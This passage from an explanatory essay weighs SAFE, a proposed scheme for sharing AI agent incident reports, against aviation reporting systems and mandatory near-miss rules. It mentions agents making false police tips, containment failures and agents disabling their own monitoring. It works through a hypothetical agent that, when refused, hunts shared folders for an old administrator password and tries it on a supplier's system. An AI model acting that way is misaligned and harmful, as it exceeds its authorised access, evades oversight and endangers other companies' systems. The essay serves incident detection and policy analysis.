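Supporters of the aviation model mostly argue that companies are repeating one another's mistakes. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that the usual system for sharing software flaws doesn't suit agents, because when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no faulty code to fix or flaw to list in a public catalogue. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that tried to gain access, was blocked and gave up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

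Critics mostly accept that argument but doubt that SAFE has copied the parts of ASRS that make people report. Under ASRS, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation gets limited immunity, and NASA holds the report and removes the pilot's identity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* argues that SAFE asks for even more revealing evidence without offering any of these protections. As Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor could learn from a candid report exactly what a company's engineers knew and when.

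The alliance is counting on companies to report anyway, because security teams already share information about attacks. Those exchanges are a weaker precedent than they seem, because the company sharing the information is usually the victim, whereas a SAFE report could amount to an admission that the company's own agent broke into someone else's computers.

Anthropic disclosed its visa applications and false police tip, so a company will sometimes admit such incidents without legal protection. But the State Department and the police had records of those events and might have traced them. A near miss that left no record outside the company would be a better test of SAFE, since the company could keep quiet about it with little risk.

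In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores doubted that lawmakers would grant AI providers immunity after the summer's containment failures. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas a body that depends on volunteers has no such leverage. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

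GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes trying safe harbours on a limited scale first. GovAI's September brief also shows why some people don't want to rely on voluntary reporting. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. GovAI wants governments to require reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious cases and follow-up on repairs.

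The forum opposes a broad duty to report near misses. It argues that voluntary channels suit them better, because mandatory reporting would bury the important cases among false alarms. Its members have an interest in avoiding the duty, but the argument has some merit because "foreseeable risk" is too vague to enforce. An engineer could apply the term to nearly every blocked tool call or to almost none.

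After comparing nine industries, Wei and Heim suggested separate systems for learning and for accountability. Their work offers a way to narrow the dispute because it treats the severity of an event and whether reporting is mandatory as separate choices, so a law doesn't have to treat all near misses alike. It could require reports of a few precisely defined events, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring, even if no harm followed. Engineers could report everything else voluntarily. The government would get fewer reports of near misses than GovAI wants, but it would know what each report meant.

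Accascina's main complaint is about who will control the lessons. SAFE gives no public institution a role like that of NASA, which has nothing to sell. He expects the founding members' concerns to shape what counts as an incident, and thinks people in other countries will find the categories hard to change after a trial period. He compares this to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. The United States initiated it in 1998, and by his account its international legitimacy did not match its power until 2016.

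He would let public bodies such as the OECD, which runs its own monitor of AI incidents, help define the categories and distribute the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to have a veto or read confidential reports. Individual reports would stay confidential, but the lessons would be public by default, with narrow, temporary exceptions that outsiders could review. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it couldn't decide alone whether publication was safe.

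This is a good rule for written warnings, which would be SAFE's main output. ASIAS wouldn't meet it, because its members keep most of its benchmarks and studies to themselves. The routine data they contribute can justify some of that secrecy. SAFE would have much less reason for secrecy, since a description of how an agent misused a password can help everyone without naming the company that reported it.

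### One near miss in two systems

Suppose a retailer asks its agent to change an order in a wholesaler's system. The system rejects the change because the agent's account can only view orders. The agent then searches the retailer's shared folders, finds an old administrator password for the wholesaler's system and tries it. The login fails because the wholesaler replaced that password a week ago. The agent reports that it couldn't change the order, and an employee phones the wholesaler instead.

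The log contains every step, but the employee has no reason to read it, so SAFE will receive no report unless somebody notices the attempt. Suppose that ten days later the wholesaler's security staff ask about a failed administrator login, and an engineer at the retailer finds the entry in the log.

She must then decide whether to report it. A successful login would clearly have been unauthorised access to another company's system. A failed login is reportable only if SAFE's final rules cover it as a near miss. If they do, the retailer sends a confidential report within four business days, preserves the evidence and gives an update on repairs within 90 days.

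SAFE's analysts could learn a lot from this one session. The agent received an error message from the wholesaler saying that the change needed "administrator rights", and then searched for "admin password". The harness had given it access to every shared folder, although the task needed only one. Two other members have reported something similar. SAFE could advise companies to restrict agents' access to folders, and publish a test in which companies leave a decoy password in a folder and see whether the agent uses it.

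But SAFE wouldn't know whether those three reports represented three attempts or 3,000, whether one harness was worse than another, or whether agents stopped doing this once companies followed its advice.

An exchange like ASIAS would start with a rule. Software would count each time an agent logged in to an outside system with a password that nobody had issued to it for that task. Suppose 200 companies run the rule on one month's logs:

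| | Retailer's harness | Other harnesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins checked | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Attempts with an unissued password | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Attempts per 10,000 logins | 6.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The retailer had one attempt in 3,000 logins and could conclude almost nothing from it. The pooled data show that its harness has about 12 times the rate of the others, so the harness maker should look for the cause. If the maker restricts access to folders and there are 40 attempts in 500,000 logins the next month, the rate will have fallen from 6.4 to 0.8 per 10,000 logins. Analysts would still need to check that companies hadn't given their agents easier work.

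The exchange also has gaps. Its records would show that the agent used a password it had not been issued, but they might omit the error message and the search that followed, because companies remove most of the text before sharing. Somebody would then have to ask the retailer for an explanation. The wholesaler would not learn about the incident from a monthly count, so the exchange would also need to run a notification service. The figures would arrive weeks after the event, by which time a warning from SAFE might already have reached other companies.

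The exchange also depends on someone thinking of the rule. Most companies would probably not check for unissued passwords until they heard of a case like the retailer's, perhaps through a report to SAFE. They could then run the new rule over the logs they had kept, including those from sessions that seemed to go well. Some of the 20 successful logins would be in those sessions, and the owners of the systems might only then learn that another company's agent had logged in.
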